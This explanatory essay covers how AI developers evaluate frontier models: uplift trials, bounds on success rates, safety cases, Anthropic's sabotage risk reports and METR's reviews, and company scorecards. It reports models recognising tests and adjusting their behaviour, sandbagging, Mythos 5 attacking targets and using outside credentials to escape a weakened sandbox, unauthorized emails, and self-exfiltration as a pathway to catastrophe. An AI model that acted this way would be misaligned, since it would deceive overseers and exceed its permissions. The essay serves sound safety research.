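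The models had done well on biology benchmarks, but they often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may also have been bad at getting help from the models. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

The trial gives a good reason not to infer laboratory uplift from a benchmark score alone, and that lesson probably still holds for the models of late 2026. But its estimate of the uplift applies to models that developers have since replaced several times, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and users may have become better at questioning them. Greater capability doesn't prove that the uplift is now large, however, since some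 of the difficulty lay in manual skills such as keeping cells free of contamination. Only a new trial could establish how much current models help.

The trial's scope was also narrow. The organizers supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they simplified some steps. But they studied only novices, so the results don't apply to a well-funded team of trained biologists.

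NIST has started to write guidance for uplift studies. On November 24, 2026, its testing center, CAISSI, released a first public draft, SP 2400-801, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI-driven uplift" is the government's new term for uplift from AI. The draft is open for comment until February 22, 2027, so American developers don't yet have a settled federal method for measuring uplift. An earlier draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers benchmarks, and its comment period ended in March 2026.

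The laboratory trial suggests that researchers measuring uplift need a way to choose the number of participants when nobody knows how often unaided novices succeed. They also have to decide whether partial progress counts as uplift, how much practice with AI to give participants, and how far a result for one model applies to its successor.

### What a run of failures shows

Some tests end without a single success. That sounds conclusive, but the true success rate may simply be too low to have produced a success in the sample. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

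**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good once n is above about 30.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 60 failed attempts and no successes, a developer still cannot rule out a success rate of nearly 5%. That rate would matter a great deal if attackers can retry easily, because someone who makes 20 independent attempts with a 5% chance each has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

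Attempts are often not independent. Suppose the 60 attempts were ten runs of each of six tasks. If the model fails one task because it lacks a piece of software, all ten runs of that task will fail for the same reason, so they count for little more than one attempt. In the extreme case, the developer has six independent results, and the upper bound is 39%. A NIST publication described by Executive Gov highlights the generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that can treat differences between tasks separately from variation between runs.

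Even a large number of independent attempts covers only the kind of task that the testers sampled, under the conditions they used. If Model M fails 3,000 times to attack web servers, its developer has learned almost nothing about its ability to attack a hospital's scanners. Attackers also look for whatever the model does best rather than picking tasks at random, and they may give it tools that the testers did not. The bound of 3/n measures only the uncertainty from chance, so a developer has to argue separately that its tasks resemble the real threat.

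### How tests can underestimate a model

Weak elicitation is the most basic problem. A model may fail a task because of a poor prompt, a missing tool or a refusal, even though a determined user could get it to succeed. McCaslin and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which single techniques, such as training a model to use tools, raised benchmark scores enough to rival those of much larger models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers therefore keep versions with fewer refusals for testing, and may train them further in the dangerous skill. But removing refusals can damage a model's abilities. In two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without, so testing both is worthwhile.

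Eliciting a model's capabilities has no natural stopping point, so the Forum suggests that testers match the effort of the attackers in their threat model. For a petty criminal, that means using common jailbreaks and easily available tools. A well-funded group could retrain a model whose weights it had obtained, so testers concerned about such a group have to retrain the model too.

A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, AISI had found that some models could strategically underperform when told to, but had found no evidence that any did so spontaneously. More capable models have appeared since then, so that finding may no longer hold.

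A saturated test, on which the best models all score near the top, can no longer distinguish a model slightly above a danger level from one far above it. Saturation can occur well below 100% because some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys. Developers respond by writing harder tests, but they must also run these on older models before they can tell how much the latest one has improved.

Time is also short. In some past releases, staff had only hours or days to consider the results before deployment. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how long the relevant teams had. More time would improve red-teaming and analysis, but a long trial would still be hard to complete before release. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks for the sessions alone and published six months after the last one. Two more new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during their trial. A developer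 can run a long trial on an earlier model and then use quicker tests to estimate how much the new model differs, although the estimate becomes less reliable as the difference grows.

Finally, the model or the way people use it may change after the test. Developers often save time by testing a snapshot, a copy of the model from before training has finished. Some are trying to check automatically that later versions do not differ too much from the snapshot, but the Forum calls these techniques unreliable. Even if the model stays the same, users discover better prompts and build better tools. They may also combine it with another model that makes up for its weaknesses, which tests of one model at a time will miss.

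Developers usually add a safety margin by assuming that users will get more out of the model than the testers did, and they set a date for testing it again. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to use model cards to predict performance three to six months ahead, or 12 to 24 months ahead if the model's weights are published.

### Models that suspect a test

Developers also run alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave, such as whether it will deceive its user to finish a task. These tests are informative only if the model behaves in them much as it would in real use. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often recognize a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may behave well only because it has detected the test, and act differently with real customers.

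A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior, so Anthropic tries to measure whether the recognition affected what the model did. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, readers cannot correct the other results for it.

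This gap has already caused a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but differed over whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested.

Bad behavior in a test is easier to interpret than good behavior. A developer might dismiss it by saying the model knew nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this excuse after the AISI incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In reconstructions of the test, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises testers to count bad behavior as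 important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes its victims are simulated is dangerous even if it wouldn't knowingly hurt anyone.

Developers can respond by training models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, which Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage. This would solve the problem if it worked, but developers would need to test whether it had, and a model that recognized that test could pass it too. Developers can also make tests more realistic, with believable files and tool responses. This helps until models learn to spot the remaining differences, and the AISI incident showed that giving a test a real internet connection can be dangerous.

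OpenAI relies partly on evidence from outside formal tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI, it monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehavior. Internal use is real work, so a model has less reason to treat it as a test. But evidence from internal use comes too late for an assessment that should precede internal deployment. Monitors can also miss misbehavior. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

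A developer can still measure part of the problem. It could run several versions of the same scenario, some looking more like tests than others, and report how often the model identifies each version as a possible test and how often it misbehaves. If the model misbehaves more in versions it identifies less often, the ordinary test results are too favorable, and the increase in misbehavior is a rough lower bound on the error.

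## The developer's justification for release

Test results cannot justify a release by themselves. Suppose a large, well-run trial finds that volunteers using Model M turn a flaw into a working attack 11% of the time, just under the 12% threshold. That result supports release only if real gangs would gain no more from the model than the volunteers did, if gangs still make about 200 attempts a year, and if the model is not too dangerous in some other way. The trial tested none of these assumptions, so the developer has to defend them and explain why, if they hold, a score of 11% means the residual risk is acceptable.

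Engineers in other industries set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It extended them to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. Its armed forces also require them for military aircraft. Under this approach, a regulator sets a goal and each operator must show how its installation meets it. A detailed rulebook for AI models would soon be out of date, though one can work well for familiar machines.

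### Claims, arguments and evidence

The main claim of a safety case is that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Narrower claims support the main claim, and evidence such as test results supports the narrower claims. The safety case also includes an argument at each level for why the supporting claims or evidence are enough to establish the claim above them.

The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published template for AI, which cited evidence for the claim that the system posed no risk of novel cyberattack but didn't explain why that evidence was sufficient.

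Researchers adapted the method to frontier models in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four arguments: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Marie Buhl and colleagues argued that companies and regulators could use such cases. Arthur Goemans and colleagues then wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. By 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included some form of safety case in their frameworks, though Ziosi and colleagues note that the cases covered only particular risks.

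Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases start too late. They describe a developer who finishes a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, for example against bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because they designed it to be. A safety case for a frontier model should therefore begin before training and include decisions such as which data to leave out. This criticism is fair, but engineers can explain why an engine resists failure much better than AI developers can explain why a model behaves as it does. Until that changes, AI safety cases will have to depend more on tests.

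### The main arguments for release

The simplest argument for release is that the model is incapable of causing the harm being assessed. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the developer lists ways an attacker could use the model, chooses test tasks that represent them, specifies the test conditions, and shows that the model fails. The developer has to assume that the list omits nothing serious, that any model capable of a real attack would pass the tests, and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. It also needs enough failures to rule out a dangerous success rate. A new prompting method that lets the model pass the tests would defeat the argument, as would an attack missing from the list.

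This argument becomes harder to make as models improve. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to use the argument and calls the argument "pretty dubious" for simple forms of sabotage by an unmonitored model.

If a model could do the harm, its developer can argue that safeguards would prevent it. Filters and identity checks protect against malicious customers, and monitoring protects against misbehavior by the model itself. This argument holds only if the safeguards detect enough attempts, staff respond before the damage is done, and neither attackers nor the model can get around the protections. A universal jailbreak defeats the argument that safeguards prevent misuse. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any filters.

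The developer must also have tested the whole safeguard. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. An attacker could look for a weakness in any of the other components. Bowman said in late 2025 that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, had all the infrastructure needed to make the argument compelling, partly because of problems with privacy and response times.

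A developer can also argue that the model can be trusted not to attempt the harm. The developer must then show that its tests would reveal dangerous goals, that the model behaves in real use as it does in tests, and that unusual situations won't change its behavior. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but this is only partial evidence of how the models would behave in real work, because the models could distinguish tests from real deployment when asked to.

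Anthropic trained three versions of a model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data, to test whether its alignment audits would expose them. These models sabotaged overtly, so catching them would reveal little about whether the audits could catch a model that misbehaves rarely and carefully. Bowman thought the trust argument almost worked for the models of 2025, but could not rule out that something unusual in a conversation would make a model depart from its normal behavior. The argument also offers little assurance against misuse, since a well-meaning model may help a criminal who poses as a security consultant.

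A developer can instead argue that release adds little to what is already available. This argument holds only if attackers can actually use a comparable model and will still be able to use it later. In the earlier example, Model M without safeguards added only $10 million a year in harm because a competitor's model was already almost as useful to the gangs. If the competitor then repairs its filter so that its model no longer helps them, Model M's added harm rises to $50 million a year and the developer's argument fails, even though Model M has not changed.

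The remaining argument is that the benefits outweigh the risk. If hospitals used Model M to repair their systems and halved the gangs' chance of finding a flaw, from 20% to 10%, the overall success rate would be 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.5%, the same as before the model existed, even with no safeguards. But hospitals would have to repair their systems as fast as gangs learned to use the model, and a hospital that couldn't afford the repairs would face twice its earlier risk. The argument also fails if the developer could get most of the benefit by giving the model only to hospitals.

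### A safety case for Model M

Suppose Model M's developer wants to offer the model to the public through its own service, with safeguards. Society will tolerate $10 million a year of added harm from attacks on hospitals, and the developer estimates that the release would add $5 million. The developer's safety case might look like this, again with invented figures.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
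|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** for the next six months, Model M will add expected harm at a rate of no more than $10 million a year. | The claims below, which together give an estimate of $5 million | Any error that more than doubles the estimate |
| Gangs make 200 attempts a year, and each success costs $50 million. | Police records and insurance payouts | Records showing more than 400 attempts a year |
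| Without safeguards, the model raises success at the bottleneck from 10% to 20%. | A trial with volunteers as skilled as the gangs | A new tool that raises success above 30% |
| Safeguards remove 90% of that uplift. | A filter that blocked 900 of 1,000 requests for attack code | A way to get more than 20% of the uplift despite the filter |
| Staff would notice a serious mistake and could restrict the model within days. | A drill in which staff did so | Theft of the weights |

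The claim about safeguards is the weakest because the evidence for it measures the share of requests blocked rather than the uplift removed. A filter that blocks 90% of requests removes 90% of the uplift only if each gang asks once. Suppose a gang can reword its request, each version has an independent 10% chance of getting through, and one success gives the gang the full uplift. Each further attempt then reduces the share of the uplift that the filter can be expected to remove.

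| Tries per gang | Chance of getting through | Added expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $5 million |
| 2 | 19% | $9.5 million |
| 3 | 27% | $13.6 million |
| 10 | 65% | $32.6 million |

The case fails if gangs are willing to try three times. The developer would then need to know how often a persistent gang gets past the filter, which testing another 10,000 single requests would not show. It could ask testers to behave like a gang for several days and measure how many end up with a working attack. It could also ban accounts that request attack code, but then it would need evidence that gangs cannot open new ones.

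Even a sound version of this case would cover only attacks on hospitals. If Model M had ten such scenarios, each adding $5 million a year, each would stay under its own $10 million limit while the total came to $50 million. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies tend to judge risks one at a time and often give no method for combining them. Harms measured in money can be added together, but it's hard to add the cost of ransomware to a small chance of a pandemic. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. It probably should, since a limit would mean little if low risk in another area could excuse exceeding it.

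### Declare and justify

The case for Model M was flawed because it assumed, without saying so, that each gang would ask only once. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, proposes that regulation require developers to identify the main assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Examples include the assumptions that threat modeling is comprehensive, that test tasks are valid substitutes for the real danger, and that elicitation is adequate. Developers would also have to justify the assumptions they use to forecast future models' capabilities.

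Under this proposal, a developer would have to stop development if evaluations showed unacceptable danger or if it could not adequately justify its assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart thought that many of the assumptions could not be justified well at the time, so a strict regulator might have halted much of frontier development. Critics could reasonably reply that no industry can prove its list of dangers complete. But requiring developers to declare their assumptions is useful even without the requirement to stop, because it takes little effort and helps reviewers decide what to examine.

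### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Anthropic has tried to write a full argument of this kind for a real model. In 2025, its policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment for any future model that crossed a certain capability threshold. No model had crossed it, so the company practiced on Claude Opus 4. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a fixed standard.

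The report concerned sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It did not cover harm in which a person's malicious intentions play the central role. Anthropic (2025) made three general claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
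- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

One test of the claim about hiding gave Opus 4 an ordinary task and a harmful secret task to complete without getting caught. When the model reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic acknowledged that it was not confident tests like this had brought out the model's full ability.

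The company had planned separate arguments from inability, trust and control, each strong enough to stand largely on its own, but according to Bowman, none of them was that strong. The team instead described nine pathways to catastrophe and explained how several partial reasons made each one unlikely. In one pathway, the model copies its own weights out of the company and operates independently. Monitoring and security were strong defenses against this, because the task is complex and the model would probably leave traces.

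The pathway in which the model leaks company secrets onto the internet was harder to dismiss. A leak is simple and needs to happen only once, and Anthropic rated its monitoring as only a weak defense. The company had tested the model in 11 scenarios where it discovered apparent wrongdoing, running each ten times, and the model never leaked anything. Even if all 110 runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a leak rate of nearly 3% in such situations. Anthropic considered this pathway the most likely to lead to a significant incident, but the least directly connected to a catastrophe.

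Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", though its staff could not agree on a probability. They listed the claims on which the conclusion depended and gave examples of what would cast doubt on each. For instance, the report might no longer apply if Anthropic trained a successor with at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning, or if fewer than 25 technical staff could see how a model behaved in a risky setting. By these criteria, the report also covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

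#### METR's review of the pilot

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, internal documents and answers to its questions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low for both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. They also agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk, and they considered the redactions reasonable. They still had three significant disagreements with the reasoning:

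- The model might not need to write down a bad intention in order to act on it. It could learn in training to misbehave by habit, and a monitor that reads its reasoning would find nothing.
- It might recognize a test in the same silent way, so Anthropic had been too confident that this had not distorted its alignment tests.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning a future model's training data. If its precautions were weak, an existing model might manage it.

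METR did not think these problems overturned the conclusion, mainly because Opus 4's abilities were limited, but that reason weakens as models become more capable.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, which is close to what Barnett and Thiergart had proposed. Two were that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability and that nobody had trained its written reasoning to look acceptable. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The correction was important because much of the argument depended on the assumption that a scheming model would reveal itself in its reasoning.

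METR's checks had limits too. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to check whether their accounts matched, but it had spoken to only one by the time it published. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the scale of training had grown. It published its list of assumptions but not Anthropic's answers.

The work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people. Its practical benefits included the discovery that several parts of the argument depended on a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking. But Anthropic published the report in late October 2025, five months after it released Opus 4, so the report would have come too late to justify the release.

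#### The later reports

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic now started its argument from experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment assessment. It used the model's limited abilities mainly to argue that the model could not undermine that assessment. The case therefore relied more than before on trust in the model and less on its inability to cause harm. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic again rated the risk "very low but not negligible", although the model had occasionally sent unauthorized emails to complete its tasks. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

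Anthropic made a separate argument that year about the risk from models automating AI research. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026) that Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, although earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully, a risk that a safety case focused only on full automation would miss.

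Anthropic's risk ratings have since risen. According to *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, the company described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". That assessment covered Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, which was for internal use only, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the assessment.

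The August argument depends heavily on the claim that severe, hidden misalignment across all of a model's work is very unlikely. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company acknowledged that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believed, that dangerous traits might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognize tests more often than it thought. Any of these would weaken the evidence that such misalignment is very unlikely.

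Two METR reviews of the August report show how much a review's terms affect what outsiders can check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

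METR had extensive access to private data for its review of automated research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. The access made METR's opinion better informed, but readers had to take more of it on trust because they couldn't see the redacted evidence.

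### Objections and safeguards against them

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official inquiry found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety". They describe a similar criticism from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence.

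Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR both reviewed the pilot, and Anthropic published both reviews. An early version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. The process clearly improved the report, but the report's conclusion stayed the same, so the pilot did not show whether a reviewer could stop a release. Anthropic also chose METR and decided what METR could see, which is one reason some people want government-licensed verifiers instead.

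Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. That is a weak reason not to use both, because the inventors of risk cases had meant them to replace safety cases. A team whose job is to argue against release has at least some incentive to find problems the developer's staff have missed.

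Stating in advance what would defeat each claim protects a safety case, just as it does a single test, and gives critics something specific to look for. The list for Opus 4 worked well because several entries contained numbers that staff could check.

Safety cases can also give a false impression of precision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single risk score can hide uncertainty, and the $5 million estimate for Model M did so. Anthropic rates risk in words instead, but nobody outside the company can tell how much worse "low" is than "very low". A range would be more informative, especially if the developer also identified the assumption that widens it most.

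Staff may also write the argument after executives have chosen a launch date. To prevent this, a developer can require a named person to approve a dated version before release and to answer for it afterward. The EU's code of practice also requires developers to give their reasons for proceeding. But the person who signs may be the executive who most wants to launch, so the company should record any dissent and send it to the board with the safety case. During the pilot, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. That answer is reassuring only if employees believe they can object without damaging their careers.

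None of these measures deals fully with dangers that nobody has imagined. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases may therefore create a false sense of safety, and they question whether a method designed for mature technology suits AI. A developer can reduce the problem by releasing a model gradually and giving its safety case an expiry date. On that date, staff would have to either defend the case again using evidence from actual use or restrict the model.

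## How developers' published assessments measure up

Most people cannot see a developer's full argument for releasing a model, so they have to rely on what the developer publishes. From that, they should be able to learn which harm scenarios the developer considered, what thresholds it applied, how it and others tested the model, what risk remains, and why it decided to release the model. Developers differ widely in how much of this they publish.

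### Grades for standing policies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

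They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | Hardly any commitment to look for risks that nobody has listed yet |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% | Words such as "severe" where a measurable limit should be |
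| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | Research plans instead of safeguards against loss of control |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% | No executive in charge of risk, except at Anthropic, and often no internal audit |

By adopting commitments that competitors have already made, a company could score up to 51% overall, nearly triple the median. Most of the easy gains are in governance, where other industries have long experience and a company can appoint a risk officer or set up an audit team without new scientific research. Risk analysis is harder to improve by copying competitors, because all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

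These scores are for companies' standing policies, not their assessments of particular models. A company might test its models thoroughly despite having a vague policy, or ignore a detailed one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that the scoring required judgment. The percentages also don't measure how safe a company is. The criteria describe practices that other industries developed over decades, and nobody has shown that a framework scoring 70% would make an AI company twice as safe as one scoring 34%, as Anthropic's did.

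Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider can't tell whether a company has broken such a promise.

### Grades for what companies do

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) comes closer to grading actual assessments. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its staff collected public documents and survey answers up to June 3, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded each domain from A to F, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

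The risk assessment domain covers tests companies have run on their current flagship models. Its six indicators are dangerous-capability evaluations, the quality of elicitation, human uplift trials, independent review of the evaluations, outside testing before release, and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). The safety framework domain covers written policies.

| Company | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Overall |
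|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

OpenAI came first in risk assessment, though the letter grades don't show its lead. The institute credited its broad set of evaluations and its work with a range of outside testers. The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a deployment against executives' wishes. That is a serious gap, because readers have little reason to trust a decision to deploy if they don't know who could have stopped it.

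None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework. The institute found that Z.ai was more transparent than its Chinese peers, and that Alibaba was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, but both failed on risk assessment.

A company could object to several parts of the grading. One indicator in the information-sharing domain gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute itself, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics. Another indicator gives credit for answering the institute's survey. Both indicators affect the overall grade but not the two domains above.

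Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether they differed by more than that.

The institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba each a D- for frameworks, although neither had published one. It explains that these grades largely reflect Chinese regulation, yet DeepSeek, which works under the same government, got an F. The institute's four framework indicators also have almost the same names as the four dimensions that Stelling and colleagues used, so their agreement in ranking Anthropic first is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated methods would be.

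Scorecards still help readers find what a company has left out, but anyone making a decision about a particular model has to read its system card.

### Two system cards compared

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, with a card it has since updated (OpenAI, 2026).

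| What a reader needs | Anthropic, Fable and Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Biological weapons, cyberattack, automated research and misalignment | Most prominently, a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step |
| Thresholds | Threshold for novel biological weapons not crossed | "Critical" threshold for cyberattack crossed |
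| Methods | Exercises with expert teams, automated audits and attempts to make the model leave its sandbox | Includes alignment evaluations, some of which OpenAI revised after launch |
| Outside testing | METR and the UK AI Security Institute | The Future of Life Institute praised OpenAI's outside testing of earlier models |
| Residual risk | Misalignment risk rated "low" | OpenAI promised before launch to be open about remaining risks |
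| Decision | Fable for everyone, with stronger safeguards; Mythos for vetted organizations | General release with stronger protections; the most advanced cyber abilities for a limited group at first |

The two companies made similar decisions after opposite findings. Anthropic concluded that its model had not crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons but restricted its biological abilities anyway. OpenAI concluded that its model had crossed its highest threshold for cyberattack and released it with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. So a reader cannot tell from a crossed threshold whether the company held the model back. The safeguards matter more, and a reader needs evidence that they work.

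OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, before a system card exists. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published before the launch, partly fills this gap by describing the company's preparations and its plan to begin with a group of testers. The Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, staff use a model widely.

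OpenAI lists its changes to the card by date, which lets readers separate what it reported at launch from what it added later. On September 22 it added results from updated alignment evaluations, and on September 29 it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An always-on agent can do things that a chatbot can't, so the product deserved its own assessment.

Anthropic splits its case on misalignment risk between two documents. The August risk report contains the longer argument, and the system card describes how the risk has changed since that report. This avoids repetition, but someone who reads only the system card will miss most of the reasoning.

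The card also became outdated quickly. Anthropic did not treat the threshold for automated research as crossed, but it reversed that position in its stock-market filing one day after the release. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disputed the original decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports some encouraging results from the card. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

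Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. Both can be true if the old filter stopped many harmless requests, but a weaker filter would also block fewer requests. To check, a reader would need to know how many harmful requests each filter let through.

### The judgment on biological risk

Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and the one for novel weapons, which turns on replacing rare specialists, CB-2.

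Anthropic has found the CB-2 decision increasingly difficult. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short too. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same judgment of that model, partly because it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

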